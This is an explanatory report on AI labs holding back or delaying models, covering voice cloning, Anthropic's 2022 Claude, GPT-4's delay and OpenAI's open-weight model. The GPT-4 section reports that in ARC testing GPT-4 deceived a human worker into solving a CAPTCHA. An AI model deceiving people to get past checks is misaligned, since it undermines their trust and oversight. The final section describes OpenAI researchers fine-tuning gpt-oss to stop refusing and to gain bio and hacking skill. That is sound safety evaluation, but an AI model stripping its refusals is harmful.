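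Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* says that VALL-E 2 was the first system of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than genuine recordings on accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker. Microsoft limited the claim to two standard collections of recordings. It called VALL-E 2 purely a research project, with no plans for a product or wider access, and warned that people could use it to impersonate someone or fool a voice-identification system. It said any wider use should come with a way to confirm the speaker's consent and a detector for synthetic speech.

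Microsoft mentioned the risks alongside its lack of release plans but didn't say the risks were the reason. Reporters connected the two, much as they had with OpenAI's wording in 2019. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* continued "but it's too dangerous to release, scientists say".

### What OpenAI held back with Voice Engine

Millions of people had heard Voice Engine before OpenAI announced it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company developed the model in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023. Two months later it offered developers six preset voices, based on professional actors. OpenAI did not give customers the option to supply their own recordings. It could still earn money from the model, so withholding this option cost it less than withholding the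 whole model would have.

OpenAI had planned to sell the cloning feature. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) relays a report that the company had set prices and meant to open it to 100 developers on 7 March 2024, under the name Custom Voices. On 29 March it announced Voice Engine without letting anyone sign up. About 10 developers were already testing it, so a small launch became a smaller one, but OpenAI still held back a finished product that had a price and a launch date. The most likely reason is in OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which called the risks "especially top of mind in an election year". That wording fits both concern for voters and fear of a scandal.

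In the same announcement, OpenAI argued that any wide release of Voice Engine should come with a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. It also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. OpenAI could build the first two safeguards but could not make banks act, so its decision to hold back the model depended partly on others.

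In December 2025 OpenAI widened access, but only to "eligible customers", according to *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). In autumn 2026 developers still had to go through the sales team. OpenAI requires them to upload a short voice sample and a recording of the same person reading a fixed sentence of consent. In 2024 it was testing a stricter method, in which the speaker reads randomly generated text. A fixed sentence is easier to fake in advance with another company's cloning tool, so approving each customer is probably the stronger protection.

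### What people could already buy

TechCrunch reported that when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, customers could already clone voices with tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and from start-ups including ElevenLabs and Respeecher. Microsoft was therefore selling one form of voice cloning in the year it withheld VALL-E 2. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), ElevenLabs had recently raised $80 million and said that its users included over 40 percent of the Fortune 500.

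People had also used such tools to do harm. Users of the message board 4chan had made hateful recordings in the voices of celebrities such as Emma Watson, and a journalist had fooled a bank's voice check with a copy of his own voice. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the presidential primary. Its maker said it had cost $150 to make with ElevenLabs technology, according to Nover's *That robot sounds just like you*.

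The Biden call showed that OpenAI's fears were reasonable, but also that a person who wanted to deceive voters did not need Voice Engine. Axios' *OpenAI reveals artificial intelligence tool to re-create human voices* (2024) predicted that others would offer the same ability with fewer safeguards, whatever OpenAI did.

Voice Engine would still have made voice cloning cheaper and more widely available. TechCrunch saw documents pricing it at $15 per million characters of text, while ElevenLabs charged $11 per 100,000, about seven times the rate. OpenAI also claimed better quality and had a far larger audience. BGR argued that people abuse whatever is easy to use, citing the fake pictures that followed the release of ChatGPT's new image generator in 2025. On that view, holding Voice Engine back did little to stop determined fraudsters but kept cheap cloning away from many people who would never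 have looked for a specialist tool.

### How people read these holds

Headlines were as dramatic as in 2019. GadgetGuy's *Google’s Imagen text-to-image AI is too dangerous for public use* and TechRadar's *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release* turned cautious statements by Google and Meta into unqualified ones. But the writers mostly took the danger seriously. TechRadar thought a tool like Voicebox could start a war, and Laptop Mag congratulated Meta on withholding the model in *You can’t use Meta‘s Voicebox AI*.

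OpenAI met more suspicion. In Bloomberg Opinion's *OpenAI Can Clone Voices. That Doesn’t Mean It Should*, the columnist Parmy Olson asked whether the company was being cautious "or using caution as a form of PR". She recalled that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full after nine months, during which it set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and she thought Voice Engine might be released within the year. It was not, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was only building demand for a launch. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) noted that the company had applied to trademark the name ten days before the announcement, a sign that it hoped to sell the product.

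Olson also questioned the safeguards. A Ukrainian YouTuber, Olga Loiek, had found hundreds of videos using her face and voice without permission. One had the watermark of HeyGen, an OpenAI testing partner that said it required consent. Olson also argued that people who cannot speak need a voice, but not a copy of somebody else's. That is true of several of OpenAI's examples, but one patient got her own voice back from a video she had recorded for a school project.

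Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had heard the technology copy her voice at a small meeting about a year earlier. In *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, she argued that the dangers were already known without a limited trial. She wanted independent assessment and the same rules for every company, because one careful developer could not protect the public from the others. Nover read the announcement as a "warning shot", which is close to what OpenAI said it intended. OpenAI had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, before the public knew about it. Those briefings could have been a sincere warning, useful lobbying or both.

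Artists and actors had a different worry, that customers could obtain every necessary consent and still replace them. OpenAI's rules on impersonation did not address this. TechCrunch compared Voice Engine's price, under $1 for an hour of speech, with the $12 to $79 an hour that voice actors earned. Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, said that the company was watching the effect on actors closely and that he expected the technology to help them reach more people.

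These holds drew less suspicion than GPT-2's mainly because readers could judge the danger for themselves. In 2019 OpenAI had described a future in which machines flooded the internet with fake news. By 2024 anyone could read about the Biden call and play the developers' audio samples to judge the likeness. It also helped that other companies already sold similar technology, so the developers' warnings were not claims to have something uniquely powerful.

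How much a developer said about holding back its model also seems to have mattered. Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave the decision a few sentences in a research announcement, and the dramatic framing came from journalists. OpenAI devoted much of its Voice Engine announcement to the risks and its reasons for waiting, as it had with GPT-2, and it was again the company accused of seeking publicity. Its history made the accusation easier to make, since Olson's main evidence was what had happened with GPT-2.

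## Anthropic's first Claude: held back in 2022, released after ChatGPT

In 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, built a chatbot called Claude and decided not to release it. Dario Amodei had founded the company the year before with his sister Daniela and other colleagues from OpenAI. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot.

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic did not publicise its decision at the time. It explained the decision afterwards and was credited with restraint, which Google never was. Many people who worry about AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money, and they argued about it again whenever the company later seemed to do the opposite.

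### Three accounts of the decision

On 8 March 2023, Anthropic first explained why it had held back Claude, in two sentences of *Core views on AI safety*, a long statement of its strategy. The explanation comes in a passage on research that makes AI more capable, which Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish because it did not want to speed up progress. It also wrote that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public.

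Amodei, the chief executive, gave TIME a more dramatic account in 2024. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He worried that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he chose to keep testing it internally. He returned to the subject in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian businessman Nikhil Kamath, and NDTV reported his remarks.

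| | Anthropic, March 2023 | Amodei in TIME, 2024 | Amodei on the podcast, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Anthropic held Claude back | To do safety research with it, and to avoid speeding up AI progress | To keep testing it, and to avoid starting a race | To avoid an arms race that would leave too little time to build safely |
| Why it then released Claude | The gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed | No reason given | Another company had started the race |
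| What the wait cost | Not mentioned | Probably billions of dollars, by Perrigo's estimate | "Very commercially expensive"; probably the lead in consumer AI |
| What the wait achieved | Not mentioned | "Not totally clear-cut"; a race began anyway | The world "gained a few months" |

The accounts agree that Anthropic had a working Claude months before ChatGPT and chose not to release it. They differ slightly on dates. Anthropic wrote that it trained the model in the spring, while Perrigo wrote that the company was just finishing it in the summer, so the hold lasted somewhere between about seven months and a year. The change in emphasis matters more. In 2023 the fear of a race was only implied, as a general wish not to speed things up, but by 2026 it was the main reason given. Only the later accounts mention what Anthropic lost by waiting. The accounts don't contradict each other, and a company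 might well say less about its motives in a strategy document than its chief executive says in an interview. But Amodei was looking back after ChatGPT had started the kind of race he said he had feared, which may have made that fear seem more central than it was.

Amodei said on the podcast that the decision was public and "well documented", but most of the documentation comes from Anthropic. Perrigo interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, all of whom worked for the company. The best outside evidence is that people at OpenAI heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, so there is little reason to doubt that Claude existed. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word that Claude was good enough to launch that summer, and that the company held it back because it worried about a race.

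### How much Anthropic gave up

Holding Claude back is evidence of Anthropic's motives only to the extent that the company expected to lose something by it, and in 2022 hardly anybody knew how successful a chatbot would be. In hindsight, the loss looks enormous. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, and Reuters later judged that Anthropic had spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

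Some of OpenAI's own employees expected ChatGPT to fail, according to a February 2023 *New York Times* article (republished by Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*). Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and people who used the newest systems every day thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

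A popular chatbot was also expensive to run. Each ChatGPT conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, probably millions of dollars a week in total, and the service often went down because it ran out of capacity. OpenAI had Microsoft's money, but Anthropic, with a fraction of OpenAI's staff, might have struggled to run a service that popular.

Anthropic therefore probably gave up a chance of great success in 2022. That chance was worth less than the billions it appears in retrospect to have lost, but giving it up was still a real sacrifice. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune, and even a modest product would have been useful to a start-up with little to sell.

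### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

Whether holding Claude back slowed anyone down depends largely on why OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several accounts of OpenAI's reasons exist, and they are mostly consistent.

According to the *New York Times* article, OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023 along with some chatbots. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model. Some executives feared rival companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought an early release would bring in feedback for improving the new model. ChatGPT was ready 13 days later. The article relies on unnamed people with inside knowledge of the company and doesn't name the rivals.

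In June 2026, Reuters reported, in a story that Inside Retail reprinted, that rumours about Anthropic's chatbot had reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. According to four people familiar with the matter, the rumours prompted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to order a competing product as fast as possible. OpenAI had earlier considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4.

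Forbes gave a less dramatic account in February 2023, reporting that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Forbes also mentioned the excitement around image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to OODA Loop, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team had spent a whole meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT at all. Some executives weren't sure it was worth their time, and the company was short of the specialised chips it would need, but Altman favoured "just trying it".

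The Reuters account is somewhat weakened by its reliance on anonymous sources who spoke more than three years after the events, while both companies were preparing to go public and each was trying to look like the leader. But the *New York Times* had already reported fear of rivals within about ten weeks of the launch, before anyone knew how the rivalry would turn out. The rumour about Claude probably decided the timing, but it was less likely to be the only reason for the launch, since OpenAI had already built a chatbot, its other ideas had disappointed, and Altman liked to try things.

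### How a leak can undo a hold

Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months assumes that Anthropic could have released Claude in the summer of 2022 and set off the same rush that ChatGPT did. If so, the hold delayed the rush by about three months. The assumption is a big one, because a chatbot from a little-known company might have failed to set off a rush, as BlenderBot did.

The result is different if we compare what happened with a world in which OpenAI never heard about Claude. OpenAI might then have kept to its plan and launched its assistant around March 2023, which would mean the rumour brought the rush forward by three or four months. So Anthropic may have delayed the rush by a few months by not launching Claude, but brought it forward by about as much by building Claude and letting word get out.

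A rumour would have this effect because anyone at OpenAI who heard that Anthropic had a chatbot would assume that a launch might follow at any moment. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI also heard that Anthropic meant to wait, and OpenAI would have had little reason to rely on that anyway.

Anthropic could have announced that it had a chatbot and would not be the first to release one. This might have calmed OpenAI, and Anthropic could not have broken the promise without the public knowing. But the announcement would also have shown every AI company that such a product was within reach, which Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in 2019, when its announcement about GPT-2 made some people more eager to copy the model.

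Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would both do fairly well if neither betrayed the other, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off. His point was that the market rewards AI companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back. The comparison also shows the weakness of holding a model back secretly. A rival that doesn't know about the hold has the same reasons to launch as before, plus a new one if it thinks Anthropic is about to launch first.

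### The delay as a costly signal

The most developed case for reading the delay as a sign of good intentions came in October 2023, in the CSET brief on costly signals by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. One of its case studies compared two attempts by language model developers to show a commitment to safety. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 describing the model's risks and the company's safety work, while Anthropic had kept Claude off the market.

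The authors thought Anthropic's delay was the more convincing of the two. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, which Anthropic could not earn back later. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their explanation that Anthropic was showing its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused among its competitors. They also believed Anthropic had acted to promote better industry norms and was not trying to make up its losses by gaining market share.

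The paper's contrast with the system card is sensible, since even a careless company can easily publish a report on a product it is already selling. But the paper's account of Anthropic's motive goes further than the evidence available in October 2023, when outsiders knew about the motive mainly from what Anthropic had written that March.

Anthropic could also earn back some of the cost of holding back Claude. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety found Amodei's warnings about AI more credible than Altman's because of that decision. By the middle of 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion. Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". In 2026 a *Wall Street Journal* article, which To Vima republished, reported that people inside Anthropic described its brand strategy as being the "healthy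 alternative" to rivals. By then a reputation for caution was clearly valuable, and the 2022 decision had helped Anthropic build one.

This doesn't make the decision a publicity exercise. A company that wanted attention for holding back Claude would have told people in 2022. Anthropic mentioned it only later, and briefly, in a passage few reporters would have picked out. It also could not have known that ChatGPT would make its restraint look so expensive. The caution reading fits the original decision fairly well, but the decision's cost falls somewhere between an installment cost and a reducible one.

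CSET's brief also helps explain why Anthropic was treated more kindly than Google, although both companies released their chatbots soon after ChatGPT. Google had talked about bias and false answers, and Bard still had both problems at launch. Anthropic said it had worried that Claude would advance the public frontier, a concern that ChatGPT had largely removed. Anthropic's release therefore seemed to follow from its reason for waiting, although it had not made that reason public beforehand.

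### Altman and Toner

Toner, who co-wrote the brief, worked at CSET but had also been on the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit since 2021. This put her in an awkward position, because the brief criticised the launch of ChatGPT and praised a competitor.

Futurism summarises a *New York Times* report on what followed. Altman wrote in an email seen by the newspaper that he had reprimanded Toner and that her paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. He thought any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the brief as an academic paper about how the public can judge the intentions of governments and companies.

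Altman then talked to other directors about replacing her. An unnamed source told the *New Yorker*, as relayed by The Decoder, that the directors compared notes and found that he had falsely claimed that some of them supported her removal. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that the board had not known about ChatGPT in advance and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

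Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, also disliked the paper. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from his October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he says he does not remember what Toner criticised but does remember that she praised Anthropic. He thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. He was still one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023.

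OpenAI's lawyer also raised a possible conflict of interest in the deposition. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely about Toner's involvement. The connection doesn't show that Toner and her co-authors misjudged the Claude delay, but it is relevant because their argument depended heavily on trusting Anthropic's explanation.

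The paper probably did more to set off the quarrel than to cause Altman's dismissal. Toner said the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. In a comment that week, quoted by Willison (2023), the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern argued that Altman was using an inoffensive page in an obscure paper as a pretext to remove Toner. Gwern reasoned that without her, Altman would have had a temporary majority and could have used it to appoint directors who agreed with him. That is speculation about Altman's motives, though it fits the reports that directors had been unable to agree on new members.

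In these accounts, Altman objected to an OpenAI director pointing out in print that Anthropic had held back Claude and that ChatGPT had started a race. None of them describes him disputing either point. The dispute made the delay much better known and associated the costly-signal reading with one side of it. After dismissing Altman, the directors spoke briefly to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership, according to Reuters, and the news infuriated many OpenAI employees. Altman was back within days, and Toner left the board.

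Toner later became less hopeful about restraint by companies. In May 2024 she and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wrote mainly about OpenAI but concluded that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. That would include Anthropic, whose restraint Toner had praised seven months earlier.

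### Had Anthropic promised to stay behind?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. This upset some people in AI safety who thought Anthropic had promised never to release a system more capable than its competitors'.

In a 2023 discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, to keep its safety research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Someone who had talked to Amodei at length in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, recalled much the same policy: Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research, sell only second-best ones, and wait for another company to move first. Others said that early investors and staff had also got this impression.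 The 2022 decision to hold back Claude was the obvious evidence for such a policy, because Anthropic had waited until another company released a model first.

Anthropic's published statement was much weaker. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress and aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrations, but it did not promise to stay behind competitors. It even warned against being so cautious that safety-minded researchers would only ever work with systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic also wrote that the gap between Claude and public systems was "smaller", which suggests that Claude was still ahead when it came out. The same commenter noticed this in 2023 and wondered how it fitted with the policy the employee had described.

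Anthropic's defenders also argued that Claude 3 barely advanced the frontier. Apart from a large gain on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it scored little better than the original GPT-4 and worse than a version that OpenAI had released in November 2023, and OpenAI was presumably working on something stronger. They also said people were confusing an intention described in conversation, which was the most Anthropic had offered, with a commitment that extreme events might override or with a solemn vow.

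The defenders were probably right that Anthropic had broken no public promise, but the critics had a fair complaint. If Anthropic let investors, recruits and supporters believe that it would stay behind, it benefited from a commitment it had never made, and it could easily have corrected that impression. This is also a risk of learning about a company from a costly signal, since outsiders inferred a rule from one act and then held Anthropic to it.

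Amodei and the senior staff who spoke to Perrigo saw no contradiction between being known for caution and selling one of the most advanced AI systems. Amodei said that how dangerous AI systems will be is "an empirical question", which Anthropic could answer only by building and studying powerful ones. He hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy Anthropic's safety measures. In 2026 he called the 2022 situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic briefly had an edge the public did not know about. That wording suggests he never regarded the hold as a standing policy, although he made the remark after the argument had taken place.

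### The policy Anthropic did publish

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It would not release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and it would stop training models that crossed particular danger thresholds if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned in Perrigo's article that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

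Critics soon thought they saw this happening. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 article, accused the company of weakening an early pledge about its fourth tier of safeguards, then the highest, just as it released Claude 4 Opus. The article's author later added a response from Anthropic and a clarification. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document where few people would look. The document was linked from Anthropic's web page on the policy's history, which did not highlight the change.

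The larger change came in February 2026, the same month that Amodei talked on the podcast about what Anthropic had lost by its 2022 decision. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0 of the policy dropped the explicit references to pausing. Anthropic now promised to put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and explain how it was handling risks. It argued that stopping would achieve little while its competitors carried on.

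Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the change showed that Anthropic's commitment to safety had always been superficial. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She had long thought that Anthropic worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harm, such as the use of Claude in fraud.

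Anthropic said little about the 2022 hold at the time, which is hard to reconcile with her reading, in which it looks like early marketing. The argument for the new policy is close to the reasoning behind that hold. In 2022 Anthropic believed it was ahead and that waiting could delay a race, and it stopped waiting once a competitor had released a chatbot. In 2026 it again saw little use in waiting while competitors continued. The 2023 policy was the exception, since it committed Anthropic to stopping regardless of what its competitors did.

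The release of Claude 3 is harder to reconcile with the 2022 reasoning, because the model was at least narrowly ahead of its competitors. Amodei might answer that a small lead over GPT-4 would not start a race that was already under way. That is plausible, but then the reasoning would rarely justify holding a model back once several companies were competing closely.

Anthropic's other conduct in 2026 supports the view that it would still accept losses for its principles. It fell out with the Pentagon over the military use of AI, and the US government barred it from doing business there, which led Anthropic to sue. Amodei also said on the podcast that the company's views on chip policy had made some of its suppliers "very angry". But these disputes were about policy and the use of its models, so they gave little indication of whether Anthropic would again hold back a finished model while others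 were selling similar ones.

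## OpenAI's delays to GPT-4 and to its open-weight model

When OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022, it was holding back a better model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August. It did not release GPT-4 until 14 March 2023, and explained the delay only that day. In July 2025, by contrast, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay a week before OpenAI was due to publish the weights of a new model. He said the model needed more safety tests and gave no new date.

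### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 for seven months

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 took part, from fields such as biological risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They tested early versions of the model, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it.

The retraining relied partly on people ranking answers and partly on GPT-4 itself. OpenAI gave a copy of the model a written list of answer types, such as a plain refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful reply. The copy sorted answers into these types, and OpenAI used the results as an extra reward in training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

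The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. It could not, although in one trial it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, by claiming poor eyesight. ARC had tested an early version without training it for the task, and OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes ARC calling its own testing "insufficient for many reasons". OpenAI's staff ran attacks on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

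OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", though "iteration" could mean almost anything. Fortune (2023) described the period as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use. Over the same period, GPT-4's score on a test of common falsehoods rose from about 30 to 60 percent, an improvement any customer would want. A sceptical writer suggested in *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months* that OpenAI may simply have needed that long to make the raw model useful, and tested its safety alongside with little extra effort. Outsiders can't separate the safety work from the product work, because much of the training made the model both more useful and harder to misuse.

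The hold also did not cover every use of GPT-4. In 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had put a version of the model into Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think that version was very risky, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for later models.

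### The forecasting exercise

One of OpenAI's reasons for delaying GPT-4 resembled the one Dario Amodei later gave for holding back Claude. OpenAI feared that GPT-4 would set off a race in which safety standards fell, bad habits spread and powerful AI arrived sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and hired forecasters to predict how changes to the launch, such as in timing, publicity or sales, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

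The forecasters expected several changes to reduce acceleration of the AI race. The two that OpenAI named were waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI didn't say how many people it had asked, what the indicators were or how large a reduction the forecasters expected.

OpenAI picked the forecasters for their record in forecasting competitions. That is a sensible test of skill, but competitions use questions whose answers eventually become known, and nobody will find out what a launch in September 2023 would have done. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental". It also did not say whether the forecasters made their predictions before or after ChatGPT came out. That matters because a delay can do more to prevent a race than to slow one that has begun.

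OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and the system card doesn't explain why. On publicity, OpenAI wrote that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability, presumably referring to ChatGPT. The GPT-4 launch was not especially quiet anyway, since OpenAI advertised that the model had scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. A fair defence of the decision is that a further delay might mainly have slowed OpenAI, since Google had already announced Bard and Anthropic launched Claude the same month. But OpenAI did not make that argument, and its forecasters had predicted something different.

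### The design that OpenAI kept secret

GPT-4's release was partial, because people could use the model but not learn how OpenAI had built it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

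Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked the two reasons the next day. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he told The Verge's James Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. Developers seldom say so plainly which motive came first, and his answer supports reading the secrecy as positioning. His answer doesn't explain the seven-month delay, which OpenAI explained separately. Copyright lawsuits are another possible reason to hide the training data, and Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked whether the data was free of pirated material.

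Rivals still learned something useful from the report. OpenAI described training small models, fitting a curve to their results and using it to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. The forecast was very accurate, even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on a huge model could take this as a sign that the results would be fairly predictable, even without knowing how OpenAI had built GPT-4.

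Many researchers objected. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that people could not judge where the model was likely to fail without knowing its training data. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face called closed models "essentially dead-ends in science" in Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023), which Library Learning Space excerpted. Willison (2023) relayed the researcher Anna Rogers's proposal that nobody should have to compare their work with a model that others cannot reproduce. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to its secrets but thought it had set a bad precedent. Jess Whittlestone, of a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not want individual companies making such decisions.

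Fortune (2023) reported that one start-up founder wanted to ask whether OpenAI would "consider a name change". The complaints differed from those about GPT-2 in 2019, when critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating its model's power. People could try GPT-4, but they were bothered that OpenAI had started to behave like an ordinary company with trade secrets.

### What rivals could have learned from the silence

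OpenAI's silence, like Anthropic's over Claude, gave competitors no reason to slow down. But the forecasters' preference for quiet suggests that an announcement would have made competitors speed up. Silence was therefore consistent with OpenAI's worry about racing, but it also helped the company keep its lead.

An email from the same months shows that Altman also thought about competition when considering releases. On 1 October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers "before Stability or someone else does". He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit and is quoted in Willison (2026). It concerned a different model and doesn't show that OpenAI delayed GPT-4 to hurt anybody, but it makes it difficult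 to attribute the silence to caution alone.

OpenAI disclosed its delay of GPT-4 only after the delay was over and could no longer hurt the company. That is one reason to agree with CSET, which found GPT-4's system card a less convincing signal than Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude.

### An open model, postponed twice

OpenAI did not publish the small model Altman had proposed. It returned to the idea in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had won over many developers with a powerful model that anyone could download. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had until then argued against open models partly on the grounds that Chinese firms would use them to improve their own.

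OpenAI first planned to release its open-weight model in early summer. In June Altman postponed it, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than safety (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, 2025). On Friday 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again. He wrote that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (TechCrunch report, reposted in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO*, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research at OpenAI, called the model "phenomenal" but added, "This one can't be deprecated" (retired) (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

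That is a good reason for thorough testing, but it was also true when OpenAI set the launch date, and Altman did not explain in his post why the tests were unfinished a week before launch.

### Training the model to do harm

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. The same day it published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of the worst that people might do with the larger model. The paper pointed out that developers usually test whether an open model refuses dangerous requests, which means little when anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. The researchers therefore trained the model for misuse themselves, as an attacker might.

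OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data. Its training included finding errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory instructions. They trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

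The question was whether either version would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety rules, which in biology means giving a novice real help in creating a known biological threat.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Harmfully trained gpt-oss against the experts | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | About level with all three |
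| Know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in procedures that are not online | 36.4% | Below | Clearly ahead |

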